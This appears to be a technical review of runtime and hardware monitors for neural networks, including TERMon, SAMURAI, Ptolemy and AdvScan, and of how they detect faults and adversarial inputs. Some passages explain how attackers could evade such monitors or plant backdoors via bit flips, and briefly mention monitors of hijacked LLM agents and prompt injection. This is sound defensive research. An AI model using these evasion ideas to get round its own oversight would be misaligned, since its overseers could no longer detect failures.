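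Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, combine the two older ideas. For simple networks, they group training inputs by on/off pattern and then draw a box around each group. For image networks, they use the minimum, maximum and share of positive values in each channel (the set of values the network computes by applying the same weights across the image). On ImageNet, a version set to detect 95% of unfamiliar images also flagged 22% of ordinary images when the unfamiliar ones were clearly different from the training images, and 66% when they were similar. Even the 22% rate would mean 330 false alarms a minute on the camera that records 25 frames a second.

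Neither of these studies measured how many of the network's errors the monitor detected. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, for a box monitor on a network that locates runways in images taken during landing. They point out that unusual activations may come from an unfamiliar image or from the network misreading a familiar one, and that the monitor cannot distinguish the two. They therefore evaluate the monitor only on whether it detects the network's errors.

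The network made a mistake on 20.2% of 2,212 simulated images. The box monitor correctly rejected 4.0% of all images, wrongly rejected 6.6%, and missed errors on 16.2%. About 38% of its warnings were correct, and it caught about a fifth of the errors. Rejecting the same number of images at random would have caught about a tenth.

The monitor did much worse when Dario and colleagues added heavy noise to the images. It flagged about 6% of the images that the network got wrong and 46% of those it got right. One likely reason is that the monitor checks the activations behind each runway the network detects, so it has nothing to check when the network detects none.

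A simpler monitor, which checked only brightness, saturation and two other image properties, rejected all of these noisy images. It also rejected almost every image with mild noise, although the network still located the runway correctly in 68% of them.

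## TERMon: eight range checks tested on faults, unfamiliar inputs and attacks

A box monitor stores two limits for every neuron it covers. TERMon checks only eight numbers per image, few enough for a small circuit to check all at once. Sateesan and Dushku presented it at a security workshop in November 2026. They tested it on damaged weights, unfamiliar images and adversarial examples, with limits meant to flag about 1% of normal images. Where it failed, they examined whether the circuit had lost information, the rule for combining the eight numbers was too simple, or the numbers hardly differed between normal and abnormal images.

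### Eight features and their normal ranges

The test network sorts small colour photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard dataset, into ten classes of animals and vehicles. It has three convolutional layers, which apply the same weights at every position in the image, followed by two fully connected layers, in which each unit has its own weight for every incoming value. The last step gives each class a probability.

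| Tap point | Features |
|---|---|
| Input image | Mean and standard deviation |
| First convolutional layer | Mean activation, share of zeros |
| First fully connected layer | Largest activation |
| Output | Top probability, lead over the runner-up, entropy |

If the output is 70% cat, 20% dog and 10% deer, the top probability is 0.7, the lead is 0.5 and the entropy is 1.16 bits. A completely certain answer has an entropy of 0, and ten equally likely classes give 3.32 bits. The input features respond to changes in lighting or contrast, the largest activation responds to weights that have become enormous, and the output features respond to an uncertain answer.

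For each class, TERMon stores a lower and an upper limit for every feature. Sateesan and Dushku set these limits from the network's behaviour on 50,000 training images. With *d* features and a false-positive budget of α, each limit excludes a share α/(2*d*) of the images assigned to the class. With eight features and a budget of 1%, each of a class's 16 limits excludes 0.0625% of its images, so together they exclude at most 1%.

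TERMon flags an image if any feature is outside the range for the class that the network chose. On 8,000 test images, the false-positive rate was 1.03%, almost exactly as intended. It could have been further off, because only about three of the roughly 5,000 training images in a class lie beyond any one limit, and limits based on so few images might not hold for new ones.

### From ranges to ternary patterns

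The circuit compares each feature with the 20 limits of the ten classes and writes a 1 for every limit the feature exceeds and a 0 for every other. For example, suppose there are only two classes and one feature, the share of zeros in whole percent. The normal range is 40 to 60 for cats and 50 to 75 for dogs. The circuit stores the lower limits as 39 and 49 so that values of 40 and 50 count as inside their ranges. The sorted limits are 39, 49, 60 and 75.

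A value in the cat range exceeds 39, so the first digit must be 1. It doesn't exceed 60 or 75, so the last two digits must be 0. It may or may not exceed 49, so the second digit can be either 0 or 1, written as x. The cat pattern is therefore 1x00, and the dog pattern is 11x0. Patterns made of 0, 1 and x are called *ternary*.

| Share of zeros | Code | Cat (1x00) | Dog (11x0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 1000 | match | no match |
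| 55 | 1100 | match | match |
| 70 | 1110 | no match | match |
| 80 | 1111 | no match | no match |

The conversion preserves the original range, because a code matches the cat pattern exactly when the value is above 39 and no higher than 60.

Memory cells hold only 0 or 1, so the circuit stores each pattern as two rows of bits, one for the required digits and one for a mask that marks which digits count. For cats, the required digits are 1000 and the mask is 1011. A value of 70 has the code 1110, which differs from 1000 in the second and third digits. The mask excludes the second digit but not the third, so the value does not match.

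Eight features with 20 digits each make a 160-digit code. TERMon compares this code with all ten class patterns at once, then uses only the result for the predicted class. The limits, patterns and masks take up 5,760 bits, or 720 bytes.

This may be more circuitry than the task needs, since TERMon discards nine of the ten results. A simpler circuit could first select the 16 limits of the predicted class, then make 16 comparisons instead of 160 and get the same answer. Sateesan and Dushku do not compare the resources the two designs would need. The ternary form would be more useful with many patterns, because special memories can search them in parallel.

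### What the prototype costs

The prototype runs on a PYNQ-Z2 board, whose main chip combines an ordinary ARM processor with FPGA logic. The monitor uses 3,733 lookup tables, the building blocks of FPGA logic, or 7% of those available. More than a third of those 3,733 tables connect the monitor to the processor. The monitor uses none of the chip's dedicated memory or multiplier blocks.

A decision takes two clock cycles, or about 15 nanoseconds at the highest clock speed of 136 megahertz. The design software estimated the power at 151 milliwatts. Switching activity accounts for 47 of these, and the rest is presumably what the chip draws whenever it is on.

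In the prototype, software on the ARM processor calculates the features, and the two cycles do not include this step. If the processor is busy, the features arrive late, so the prototype does not yet offer the fixed response time that Sateesan and Dushku give as a reason for using hardware. They plan to move the calculations into the circuit. The standard deviation needs squares and the output probabilities need exponentials, so the complete monitor would probably be considerably larger.

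### Harmful and harmless bit flips

To test TERMon on damaged weights, Sateesan and Dushku flipped random bits in the network's 32-bit weights, stopping to take measurements after 1, 10, 50, 100, 200 and 500 flips. They did this three times, each time starting from the undamaged network. Each cell below gives the accuracy lost, in percentage points, and the share of test images that TERMon flagged.

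| Total flips | First run | Second run | Third run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0; 1.0% | 0.0; 1.0% | 0.0; 1.0% |
| 10 | 0.0; 1.0% | 72.7; 100% | 0.0; 1.0% |
| 50 | 49.6; 66.6% | 72.7; 100% | −0.1; 1.0% |
| 100 | 49.6; 66.5% | 72.7; 100% | 0.0; 1.0% |
| 200 | 49.6; 66.6% | 73.3; 100% | 0.0; 1.1% |
| 500 | 61.8; 81.4% | 73.3; 100% | 73.7; 100% |

In eight of the 18 tests, the flips did no measurable harm, and TERMon flagged 1.0 to 1.1% of images, the same as for the undamaged network. In the other ten, the network lost between 49.6 and 73.7 points, and TERMon flagged 88.1% of images on average.

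The 88.1% average is weaker evidence than ten independent tests would give, because each test includes all the earlier flips of its run. The first run has the same loss after 50, 100 and 200 flips, presumably because the same damaged weight caused it each time. In effect, the average is based on three runs and perhaps four or five damaging flips.

However, the fault may not have affected the images that TERMon left unflagged. A damaged weight has no effect when the activation it multiplies is zero. Suppose that accuracy falls from the usual 84% to 10%, the level of guessing, on affected images and stays the same on the others. An overall loss of 49.6 points then means that the fault affected 49.6 ÷ 74 = 67% of the images, and TERMon flagged 66.6%. For the loss of 61.8 points, the same calculation gives 84%, and TERMon flagged 81.4%. The monitor probably flagged nearly all the affected images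 and few of the others.

As in the earlier fault experiments, which bits flip matters far more than how many. Ten flips ruined the network in the second run, while 200 had no effect in the third. In tests on 16-bit networks, *RangeGuard* (2026) found that errors in the sign and fraction had little effect until about one bit in 100,000 was wrong, whereas exponent errors could cause failures at an error rate of one in a trillion.

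Even an enormous weight can be harmless if it is negative. It pushes its unit's total far below zero, and the network then sets that total to zero. The network loses one unit out of many, and the largest activation does not rise.

The BARE-AI experiments left open whether harmless flips leave a trace in activation statistics. Harmless flips left no trace in TERMon's eight features, yet Rahaman and colleagues report 91.3% detection accuracy for single random flips. The two results do not strictly contradict each other, because BARE-AI collects more statistics from more layers. But a flip in the lowest fraction bit changes a 32-bit weight by about one part in eight million, and it is hard to see how that could stand out from the ordinary differences between images. One possible explanation is that Rahaman and colleagues ran the clean and damaged networks on the same images, as they did when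 training the detector, which would make tiny changes much easier to detect.

### Smaller number formats

TERMon also flagged every image in the five harmful tests with 8-bit floating-point weights (FP8). In all five, a flip had turned a weight into NaN, the code for an undefined number. NaN spreads through every calculation that uses it, so a simple check for NaN would probably have worked just as well. The other 13 FP8 tests were harmless, and TERMon flagged about 1% of the images in each.

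In one FP8 run, the network failed after 100 bit flips, worked normally after 200 and failed again after 500. If the flips accumulated, one of the second hundred must have repaired the undefined weight by chance. With roughly 4.8 million weight bits, the odds of that are about 1 in 7,000, so there may be an error in the experiment or the published table.

With 8-bit or 4-bit integer weights, even 500 random flips hardly affected accuracy, so there was nothing harmful to detect. More runs might have found harmful cases. In *Rotated Robustness* (2026), 26 of 500 trials with random flips made an 8-bit language model collapse, while most left it close to normal. If harmful cases were equally rare in the CIFAR-10 network, three runs would miss them about 85% of the time.

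### From flags to alarms

A false-positive rate of 1% per image makes a false alarm likely over many images. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, calculates that a 5% rate per check gives a 40% chance of at least one false positive over ten independent checks. If TERMon raised an alarm at every flag, its 1.03% rate would give a 64% chance of at least one false alarm in 100 images.

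TERMon therefore raises an alarm only when it has flagged at least two of the last three images. If it flags each image independently with probability *p*, the probability of an alarm in a given window of three is

P = 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³.

The first term covers the three ways to get exactly two flags, and the second covers three flags. For a healthy network, *p* is 0.0103, so P = 3 × 0.0103² × 0.9897 + 0.0103³ ≈ 0.0003, or 0.03%. For the harmful fault with the lowest flag rate, *p* is 0.665, and P is 0.444 + 0.294, or about 74%.

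The average number of images until the first alarm is (1/*p* + 2 − *p*) ÷ (2*p* − *p*²). The table includes a device that receives only pictures of house numbers, a kind of image that was not in the network's training data.

| Condition | Images flagged | Alarm per window | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy network | 1.03% | 0.03% | about 4,800 images |
| House numbers only | 13.6% | 5% | 36 images |
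| Harmful fault with the lowest flag rate | 66.5% | 74% | 3 images |

A weak signal can thus be useful if the problem persists, but false alarms are still too frequent for many purposes. At 25 frames a second, the camera from the first section would trigger one about every three minutes.

Sateesan and Dushku also consider a stricter rule that requires four flags among six images. By their calculation, a healthy network would cause one false alarm in 9.2 million images, or about one every four days on the same camera. The rule would still detect the fault in the last row within twelve images 94% of the time, compared with at least 99% under the two-of-three rule.

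All these figures hold only if one flag does not make the next more likely. CIFAR-10 consists of separate photographs, but successive frames from a camera are nearly identical. If one scene causes a flag, the next frames will probably cause flags too, and the two-of-three rule gives little protection against false alarms. In the worst case, the false-alarm rate per window would approach the original 1%. Sateesan and Dushku say that TERMon needs testing on normal images in their recorded order.

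### Unfamiliar images and attacks

The monitor has only one chance to flag a single unfamiliar image or attack, so the flag rate per image matters. Sateesan and Dushku tested it on photographs of house numbers (SVHN), CIFAR-10 photographs with fog, noise, blur and similar defects added at five strengths (CIFAR-10-C), and adversarial examples.

They made these with two methods, FGSM and PGD. Both calculate how to change the pixels to increase the network's error. FGSM makes the change in one step and PGD in several, here ten. Neither changed any pixel value by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. From 4,000 photographs, FGSM produced 3,233 images that fooled the network and PGD produced 3,339. The flag rates below cover only those images.

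| Test images | Flagged |
|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 1.03% |
| House numbers | 13.6% |
| Contrast defect, strongest level | 76.2% |
| Fog, strongest level | 15.3% |
| Brightness defect, strongest level | 5.7% |
| Impulse noise, strongest level | 5.1% |
| Snow, strongest level | 4.1% |
| Each of the ten other defects, strongest level | under 2.3% |
| Successful PGD attacks | 16.1% |
| Successful FGSM attacks | 1.3% |

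Contrast is the exception because TERMon measures it almost directly. The pixel values in a low-contrast image lie close together, so their standard deviation is low. A limit on the standard deviation alone would have caught 82.4% of these images at the same false-positive rate. Blur and most kinds of noise change several features slightly, but none enough to fail a range check.

The separate ranges for each class helped only against PGD. With one range for all classes, TERMon flagged 4.1% of those images instead of 16.1%. When an attack makes the network classify a cat as a truck, TERMon checks the image against the truck ranges, and it may fall outside them. For damaged weights, the average was 88.1% with either method. A device that needs protection only from memory faults could omit the class patterns and most of the circuit.

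Even the higher rates are too low for judging single images. Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, give the formula for *precision*, the share of flags that are correct:

precision = π*D* ÷ (π*D* + (1 − π)*F*),

where π is the share of abnormal cases, *D* the detection rate and *F* the false-positive rate. If 2% of a device's images were house numbers, 0.02 × 0.136 ÷ (0.02 × 0.136 + 0.98 × 0.0103) = 21% of TERMon's flags would be correct. If 2% were successful FGSM attacks, the figure would be 2.5%, scarcely better than flagging images at random.

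### Circuit, rule or features

Sateesan and Dushku first ruled out the encoding as the reason TERMon missed so much. The ternary result matched that of an ordinary range check on every image, including those from the tests with damaged weights.

That agreement took several attempts, and the earlier designs show how an encoding can destroy a usable signal. The first design turned the features into a short code by recording which side of several random planes they lay on. Such a code preserves the proportions between the features but not their size, so (1, 2) and (100, 200) get the same code. It therefore loses the change in size that occurs when a weight becomes enormous. This design flagged a smaller share of house numbers (0.27%) than of ordinary photographs (0.71%).

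The next design was the 24-bit fingerprint from the previous section, which tolerated 10 differing bits. One stored fingerprint accepted 27.1% of codes, which is the sum of the binomial coefficients C(24, *k*) for *k* from 0 to 10, divided by 2²⁴. The monitor stored five fingerprints, which together would accept about 79% of all codes if their accepted regions overlapped only by chance. No distance separated normal from abnormal images well.

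Misplaced thresholds were just as damaging. One version divided the normal values of each feature into 16 equally full bins. The lowest threshold was at the 6.25th percentile, far above the 0.0625th percentile where the normal range begins, and the highest was correspondingly too low. Every digit in every pattern became an x, so the monitor accepted everything. Evenly spaced thresholds widened the ranges because each limit had to move outward to the next threshold. Detection of the fault that reduced accuracy by 49.6 points fell from 66.6% to 2.0%. The final design avoids the problem by using the range limits as thresholds.

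With the encoding ruled out, the remaining suspects were the decision rule and the features. Sateesan and Dushku tested the rule with a software detector that considers all eight features together. It calculates the *Mahalanobis distance*

*D*² = (**x** − **μ**)ᵀ **Σ**⁻¹ (**x** − **μ**),

where **x** holds an image's features, **μ** their averages for the predicted class, and **Σ** describes how much the features normally vary and which of them rise and fall together. This detector can flag an unusual combination even when each feature is within its own range.

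| Test | TERMon | Mahalanobis, same eight features |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful fault with the lowest flag rate | 66.5% | 66.4% |
| House numbers | 13.6% | 4.9% |
| Contrast defect, strongest level | 76.2% | 27.6% |
| Successful PGD attacks | 16.1% | 2.5% |

The more elaborate rule was no better than TERMon at detecting the fault and did worse on everything else in the table. On FGSM, its detection rate was also close to the false-positive rate. A distance that combines all the features can dilute a large change in one of them, whereas TERMon raises an alarm when any one feature leaves its range.

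Sateesan and Dushku then increased the reference detector's features from 8 to 232 by adding the mean activation of each channel in the three convolutional layers. Detection of house numbers rose only from 4.9% to 5.4%. They conclude that these activation summaries differ too little between ordinary photographs and house numbers to detect the house numbers at a 1% false-positive rate.

The evidence for that conclusion is good but incomplete. TERMon extracted more information from the eight features than the Mahalanobis detector did, so a low score from that detector doesn't prove the information is absent. A range check on all 232 features, or a classifier trained on them, might do better. Channel means also don't record where in the image a channel was active.

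On a heavily damaged network, the reference detector caught 66.4% of images using the eight features but only 1.3% using the 128 channel means of the last convolutional layer. Sateesan and Dushku attribute this to dilution among many features, but there may be a simpler explanation. If the convolutional layers use the common 3-by-3 filters, about five-sixths of the network's weights are in the fully connected layers, which come later in the calculation. A fault there cannot change the channel means, because the network has already computed them. In that case, the channel means failed because of their tap point, and changing their number would not have helped.

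### A high AUROC with little detection

A measure can have a fairly high *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) and still miss most abnormal cases when few false positives are allowed. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal case scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The entropy of the output had an AUROC of 0.836 for telling house numbers from ordinary photographs, but it caught only 2.8% of the house numbers when the threshold was set for 1% false positives.

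The two figures are compatible because the AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, while a monitor uses one. For example, a set of 100 ordinary photographs could include 80 easy ones with an entropy of 0.2 and 20 difficult ones with an entropy of 2. If every house number has an entropy of 1, it scores higher than 80 of the 100 photographs, so the AUROC is 0.8. But any threshold low enough to catch a house number also flags the 20 difficult photographs, which is a false-positive rate of 20%, so a monitor limited to 1% catches no house numbers.

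The real images gave a similar result. The network's predictions for some ordinary photographs were uncertain, with entropy as high as that of many house numbers. If the scores of both groups had followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.836 would have meant about 17% detection at the 1% false-alarm rate. The difficult photographs reduced detection to 2.8%.

A better network might have fewer of them. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Park et al., 2026) tested many software detectors on the same two image collections with a different network. The top probability alone had an AUROC of 0.915, and the best detector reached 0.945. The paper gives no detection rates at 1% false positives, so it is unclear whether any of these detectors would be usable on a device that can tolerate few false alarms.

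Monitors of language models have the same problem. Gao tested one that reads an AI agent's activations and predicts whether the agent will carry out instructions that an attacker has hidden in its data. Its AUROC was 0.922, but at a threshold set for 5% false alarms, it detected none of 38 cases. Other monitors in the same test had false alarm rates of 19 to 20% at thresholds meant to give 10%.

Setting a threshold for a very low false-positive rate also takes a lot of normal data. Gao uses a standard formula, *m* ≥ log δ ÷ log(1 − α), where *m* is the number of independent normal cases needed to confirm a false-positive rate of at most α, and δ is the probability of being wrong. With δ at 5%, confirming a rate of 5% takes 59 cases and a rate of 1% takes 299. Each of TERMon's limits allows a rate of only 0.0625%, which takes about 4,800 images to confirm, nearly as many as CIFAR-10 has in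 a class. A factory with a few hundred images of each product would have to accept less certain limits or use one range for all classes.

### Flips and inputs chosen by an attacker

Sateesan and Dushku tested one network with about 600,000 weights on one collection of photographs. They do not know how the monitor would perform on a larger network, where the largest activation in one layer might be a poorer sign of damage elsewhere. They also excluded faults in arithmetic circuits and in activations, and flipped weight bits only at random.

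An attack on the weights may not look like random damage. Li, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, showed that flipping a single bit can plant a backdoor in a network with full-precision weights. The network still classifies ordinary images accurately, so TERMon's features might stay normal until the attacker's trigger pattern appears. A hash of the affected weights would reveal the change at the next check, unless the attacker could also replace the stored hash.

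The adversarial examples were also easier to detect than a real attacker's might be. FGSM and PGD alter inputs only to fool the network, and TERMon still missed most of the resulting examples. An attacker who knew the stored limits could try to fool the network while keeping all eight features within the ranges of the wrong class. Sateesan and Dushku leave such attacks to future work and claim no protection against adversarial inputs.

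The two-of-three alarm rule makes isolated attacks even harder to catch. If TERMon flags a manipulated image that appears only once, it raises no alarm unless one of the two images before or after it is also flagged. An attacker may need only one accepted image to open a door lock.

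## SAMURAI: performance counters as a detector of adversarial inputs

SAMURAI (Safeguarding Against Malicious Usage and Resilience of AI), the forerunner of BARE-AI, feeds data from its AI performance counters to TANTO, a trained on-chip classifier that classifies each input as adversarial or not. In March 2025, Rahaman and colleagues reported that the classifier distinguished altered images from ordinary ones with an accuracy of about 90 to 98%. TERMon later did far worse with similar statistics, flagging only 1.3% of the images that FGSM had altered to fool its network.

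### Event counters in ordinary processors

Manufacturers added event counters to ordinary processors to help programmers debug their code and find the parts that run slowly. Software can read a counter at any time, or the processor can interrupt the program after a set number of events so that software can read the counter then.

The detector proposed in *On the Feasibility of Online Malware Detection* (2013) was trained on a few variants of a malware family and then recognised many others. Later results have been modest. In *On the Performance of Malware Detection Classifiers Using Hardware Performance Counters* (2026), a small neural network was right 82.3% of the time with 16 counters, 79.0% with four and 76.6% with two.

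The counts can also be badly wrong. Das and colleagues ran a short program that repeats one memory operation a million times. It should execute 1,000,007 instructions and no branches, but the counters recorded 253 instructions and 246 branches. The processor apparently counts the whole repetition as one instruction. Most of the other counted events came from page faults, which occur when a program accesses memory that the operating system has not yet supplied. A malicious program can deliberately cause page faults to change the counts a detector relies on.

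Das and colleagues also rebuilt a published detector for return-oriented programming, an attack that strings together fragments of a program's own code. Each fragment ends in a return instruction that the processor mispredicts. The detector raises an alert when six such mispredictions occur within 18 instructions. On a computer also playing videos in a browser, it raised 79 correct alerts and 2,019 false ones, so fewer than 4% were correct.

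Zhou, Gupta and colleagues criticised shortcomings in this research in 2018, and wrote in *A Cautionary Tale about Detecting Malware Using Hardware Performance Counters* (2021) that many researchers had since avoided them. But better measurement does not make the ransomware inside Notepad++ detectable, because its counts resembled those of harmless software.

### What SAMURAI counts

Rahaman and colleagues argue that processor counters are a poor way to monitor neural networks because they record nothing about layers or activations. SAMURAI therefore places its counters inside the accelerator. A control circuit stores the readings in a protected memory, and the user can choose which counters to switch on.

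Not every counter on their list can help to detect an attack.

| Counter, per layer unless stated | Can an altered image change it? |
|---|---|
| Number and share of zero activations | Yes |
| Average, largest and smallest activation | Yes |
| Entropy | Yes |
| Multiplications and other operations | No, in an ordinary accelerator |
| Images processed per second, whole network | Only if the calculation time depends on the image |

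A network such as VGG16 performs the same number of multiplications for every image of a given size, unless the accelerator skips multiplications by zero. In that case, operation counts would provide largely the same information as zero counts.

Rahaman and colleagues emulated the counters in software rather than using hardware circuits. Their hooks, which are functions that run whenever a layer finishes its calculation, read the activations and computed the statistics. This is a reasonable way to find out whether the statistics are informative, but it doesn't test the counters' timing, rounding or protection from tampering.

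### How DeepFool alters an image

All the altered images came from one attack, DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that makes a network choose a different class. For an image *a* and a network whose answer is *t*(*a*), it tries to find

min ‖*p*‖₂ such that *t*(*a* + *p*) ≠ *t*(*a*),

where ‖*p*‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

Suppose a classifier has two classes separated by a straight boundary, and its score *f*(*x*) = **w**·*x* + *b* is positive for "cat" and negative for "dog". The shortest path from an input *x* to the boundary is *p* = −*f*(*x*)**w**/‖**w**‖². With **w** = (3, 4), *b* = −5 and the input (3, 1), the score is 8. DeepFool changes the input by (−0.96, −1.28), which brings the score to 0, and a tiny further step changes the class to "dog". The boundaries of a real network are curved, so DeepFool repeats the calculation until the class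 changes.

FGSM changes every input value by the same amount, each in the direction that increases the error. If that amount is 2, the input becomes (1, −1) and the score falls to −6. With the usual conversion of scores into probabilities, the probability of "cat" was 99.97% before the attack. After DeepFool, "cat" and "dog" are almost equally likely, but after FGSM the probability of "dog" is 99.8%.

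The smaller attack can therefore be easier to detect, because the near tie would produce two warning signs, higher output entropy and almost no lead for the top class. DeepFool was designed to measure how robust a network is. A real attacker would probably push the image further past the boundary so that a little camera noise couldn't undo the attack, which would also remove the near tie.

### The reported accuracy

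Rahaman and colleagues tested three image classifiers on CIFAR-10, MNIST and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes). They tried six methods for TANTO, and each cell shows the lowest and highest accuracy among them.

| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 93–98% | 90–96% | 91–96% |
| ResNet18 | 92–97% | 94–98% | 94–98% |
| AlexNet | 95–96% | 94–97% | 95–98% |

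The LSTM was the best or nearly the best in every case. However, logistic regression, which only compares a weighted sum of the statistics with a threshold, reached 91 to 95%, so most of the difference between ordinary and DeepFool images must be simple enough for a weighted sum to capture. Logistic regression would also need a much smaller circuit than an LSTM.

TANTO learned from labelled DeepFool images and was tested on no other attack, so the accuracies show how well it recognises more examples of the attack it was trained on. Rahaman and colleagues write that SAMURAI significantly outperforms conventional software, but they did not run any other detector for comparison.

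The SAMURAI paper also does not explain how the recordings were divided between training and testing. If the split was random, an ordinary photograph may have been in the training set while its altered copy was in the test set. The published procedure also records ordinary and altered images in separate passes, and a computer may run slightly faster in one pass than in the other. If TANTO received the throughput counter as an input, it could have learned partly to tell the two passes apart.

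### Running time

Rahaman and colleagues report overheads of 3.9 to 20.7%, but they divided TANTO's time by the total time, including TANTO. The usual measure of a slowdown divides the added time by the network's running time without TANTO.

| Network and images | Network alone | TANTO | Reported overhead | Increase over original time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, MNIST | 1.10 s | 0.045 s | 3.9% | 4.1% |
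| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.58 s | 0.034 s | 5.5% | 5.9% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-100 | 1.27 s | 0.219 s | 14.7% | 17.2% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 1.17 s | 0.289 s | 19.8% | 24.7% |
| ResNet-101, CIFAR-100 | 1.40 s | 0.365 s | 20.7% | 26.1% |

The total in every row is the network's time plus TANTO's, which assumes that collecting the statistics takes no time. It is also unclear why TANTO took almost five times as long for VGG16 on CIFAR-100 as on MNIST, since the network has the same layers in both cases. For ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, the study gives timings but no detection accuracies.

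We can infer little about a finished chip from these percentages. Even AlexNet took more than half a second to process each CIFAR-10 image, which is only 32 pixels wide. If an accelerator cut that to 10 milliseconds and TANTO still took 34, adding TANTO would more than quadruple the time per image. A dedicated circuit for TANTO would presumably be much faster, but the study gives no estimate of its speed, area or power. Rahaman and colleagues synthesised similar counters only later, for BARE-AI.

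### How many alarms would be true

Rahaman and colleagues report no false-positive rate, and one cannot be calculated from the accuracy alone. They make one altered copy of each image, so the accuracy is presumably the average of the share of attacks that TANTO detects and the share of ordinary images that it accepts. An accuracy of 98% could mean that TANTO misses 2% of attacks and flags 2% of ordinary images, or that it detects every attack and flags 4% of ordinary images.

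Suppose that TANTO makes 2% errors on each class and that one input in 10,000 is an attack. Among a million inputs there are then 100 attacks, of which it detects 98. It also flags 2% of the 999,900 ordinary inputs, or 19,998. The share of true alarms is

98 ÷ (98 + 19,998) ≈ 0.5%,

or about one in 200. On a camera that records 25 frames a second, there would be one attack every 400 seconds or so and about 200 false alarms in between.

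The calculation assumes that the error rates in use match those in the test, and the frequency of attacks is only an illustration. If one input in 100 were an attack, a third of the alarms would be true. The share of true alarms depends just as much on how the errors divide between attacks and ordinary images. All the detectors below would be 98% accurate on an even mix of the two.

| Ordinary images flagged | Attacks detected | True alarms, with one attack per 10,000 inputs |
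|---|---|---|
| 4% | 100% | 1 in 400 |
| 2% | 98% | 1 in 205 |
| 0.1% | 96.1% | 1 in 11 |
| 0.01% | 96.0% | 1 in 2 |

The last detector might be worth having, but the first would be useless for almost any purpose. Telling them apart takes many ordinary images. Confirming a false-positive rate of 0.01% requires about 30,000 independent images without a single false alarm, according to the formula Gao uses for alarm thresholds, but the test sets of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and MNIST contain only 10,000 each.

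### Ptolemy: following the path through the network

An earlier design, *Ptolemy* (Gan, Qiu and colleagues, 2020), kept much more detail about each calculation. The proposed hardware records which units contributed most to an answer and compares this *activation path* with the usual path for the same class.

The method starts at the output and works backwards. For each important unit, it ranks the products of input and weight that sum to the unit's total, and keeps the fewest that together supply at least a share θ of that total. The inputs it keeps are the important units in the layer before. Suppose a unit receives the activations 0, 3, 0 and 5 with weights 1, 1, 1 and 2. The products are 0, 3, 0 and 10, and the total is 13. With θ at 0.5, the fourth input alone is enough, so the path for this layer is 0001. With θ at 0.9, the second input is needed too, and the path is 0101. Usually fewer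 than 5% of a network's units are important.

The path of a class contains every unit that was important for any training image of that class that the network classified correctly. For a new image with path P and a predicted class with path P*c*, the similarity is

S = (number of units in both P and P*c*) ÷ (number of units in P).

A small random forest then classifies the image as adversarial or not based on the similarity. Ptolemy works on the same principle as TERMon's separate ranges for each class, but keeps one bit for each unit instead of eight numbers for the whole network.

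Gan and colleagues estimated the overhead by synthesis and simulation. The extra circuits enlarged a small accelerator by 5.2%, mostly because of added memory. The most accurate version has to sort many products, so AlexNet took 12.3 times as long as usual and ResNet18 took 195 times as long. A faster version works forwards through the network, keeps the units whose values exceed a fixed threshold, and does most of this while the accelerator calculates the next layer. It added only 2.1% to AlexNet's running time, but ResNet18 still took 2.1 times as long, and detection was less accurate.

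On AlexNet, the most accurate version had an AUROC of 0.94, averaged over five attacks including DeepFool and FGSM, which is better evidence than a test on a single attack. However, if the scores of ordinary and altered images followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with this AUROC would catch only about 45% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%. If one input in 10,000 were an attack, about one alarm in 220 would be correct. Gan and colleagues give a false-positive rate for only one network, DenseNet, where they report 100% detection and no false positives.

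Detectors of adversarial examples have often failed against attackers who knew how the detectors worked. Gan and colleagues therefore built an attack against Ptolemy that alters an image until its activations resemble those of an ordinary image from another class. Detection became less accurate as the attack matched more layers, but Ptolemy still detected many of these images. The attack could only imitate the activations, because Ptolemy chooses important units using ranking and thresholds, which the usual optimisation methods cannot handle. A better search might evade Ptolemy more often, but Gan and colleagues leave that to future work.

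### Why TERMon missed FGSM

The gap between SAMURAI and TERMon is probably due in part to the different attacks used. DeepFool leaves the top two classes with nearly equal probabilities, whereas FGSM may leave one class with a high probability. Gan and colleagues found nearly equal top-two probabilities after the Carlini-Wagner attack, which, like DeepFool, looks for small changes. TERMon's detection rate was also much higher for PGD than for FGSM. Sateesan and Dushku did not test TERMon on DeepFool, so its detection rate for that attack is unknown.

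TANTO and TERMon also differed in their training data. TANTO learned from labelled attacks, while TERMon's limits were based only on ordinary images. A classifier trained on attacks can learn that a slightly low average in one layer and a slightly high one in the next are suspicious together, whereas TERMon flags only values that are extreme on their own. Labelled examples don't guarantee success, however. *(A)iSpy* (2026) describes a random forest trained on counters like SAMURAI's to detect malicious code hidden in the software that runs a model, but the counters showed no reliable sign of it.

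TANTO also had more information than TERMon. If its recordings cover 10,000 test images and their altered copies, they contain 5 to 26 kilobytes per image, while TERMon's eight features take up 16 bytes. FGSM might change many layers slightly without changing any of the eight features much.

*AdvScan* (Paul and Zuzak, 2026) provides some evidence that FGSM does leave a trace in hardware. Paul and Zuzak measured the power consumption of two small microcontrollers running image classifiers and other compact networks. They used a statistical test to compare each measurement with a profile of ordinary inputs, so the detector needed no examples of attacks. In 318,400 tests with FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner attacks, it missed 40 attacks and raised no false alarms.

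The detection rate of 99.984% implies that about 250,000 of these inputs were attacks and 68,000 were ordinary. If the ordinary inputs were independent, they would show that the false-positive rate is below about 0.005%. With one attack per 10,000 inputs, at least two in three alarms would be real attacks, a far stronger result than SAMURAI's. This result may not carry over to large accelerators, because many operations overlap in a grid of thousands of multipliers. A microcontroller performs its operations more or less one after another, so its power trace follows the calculation step by step.

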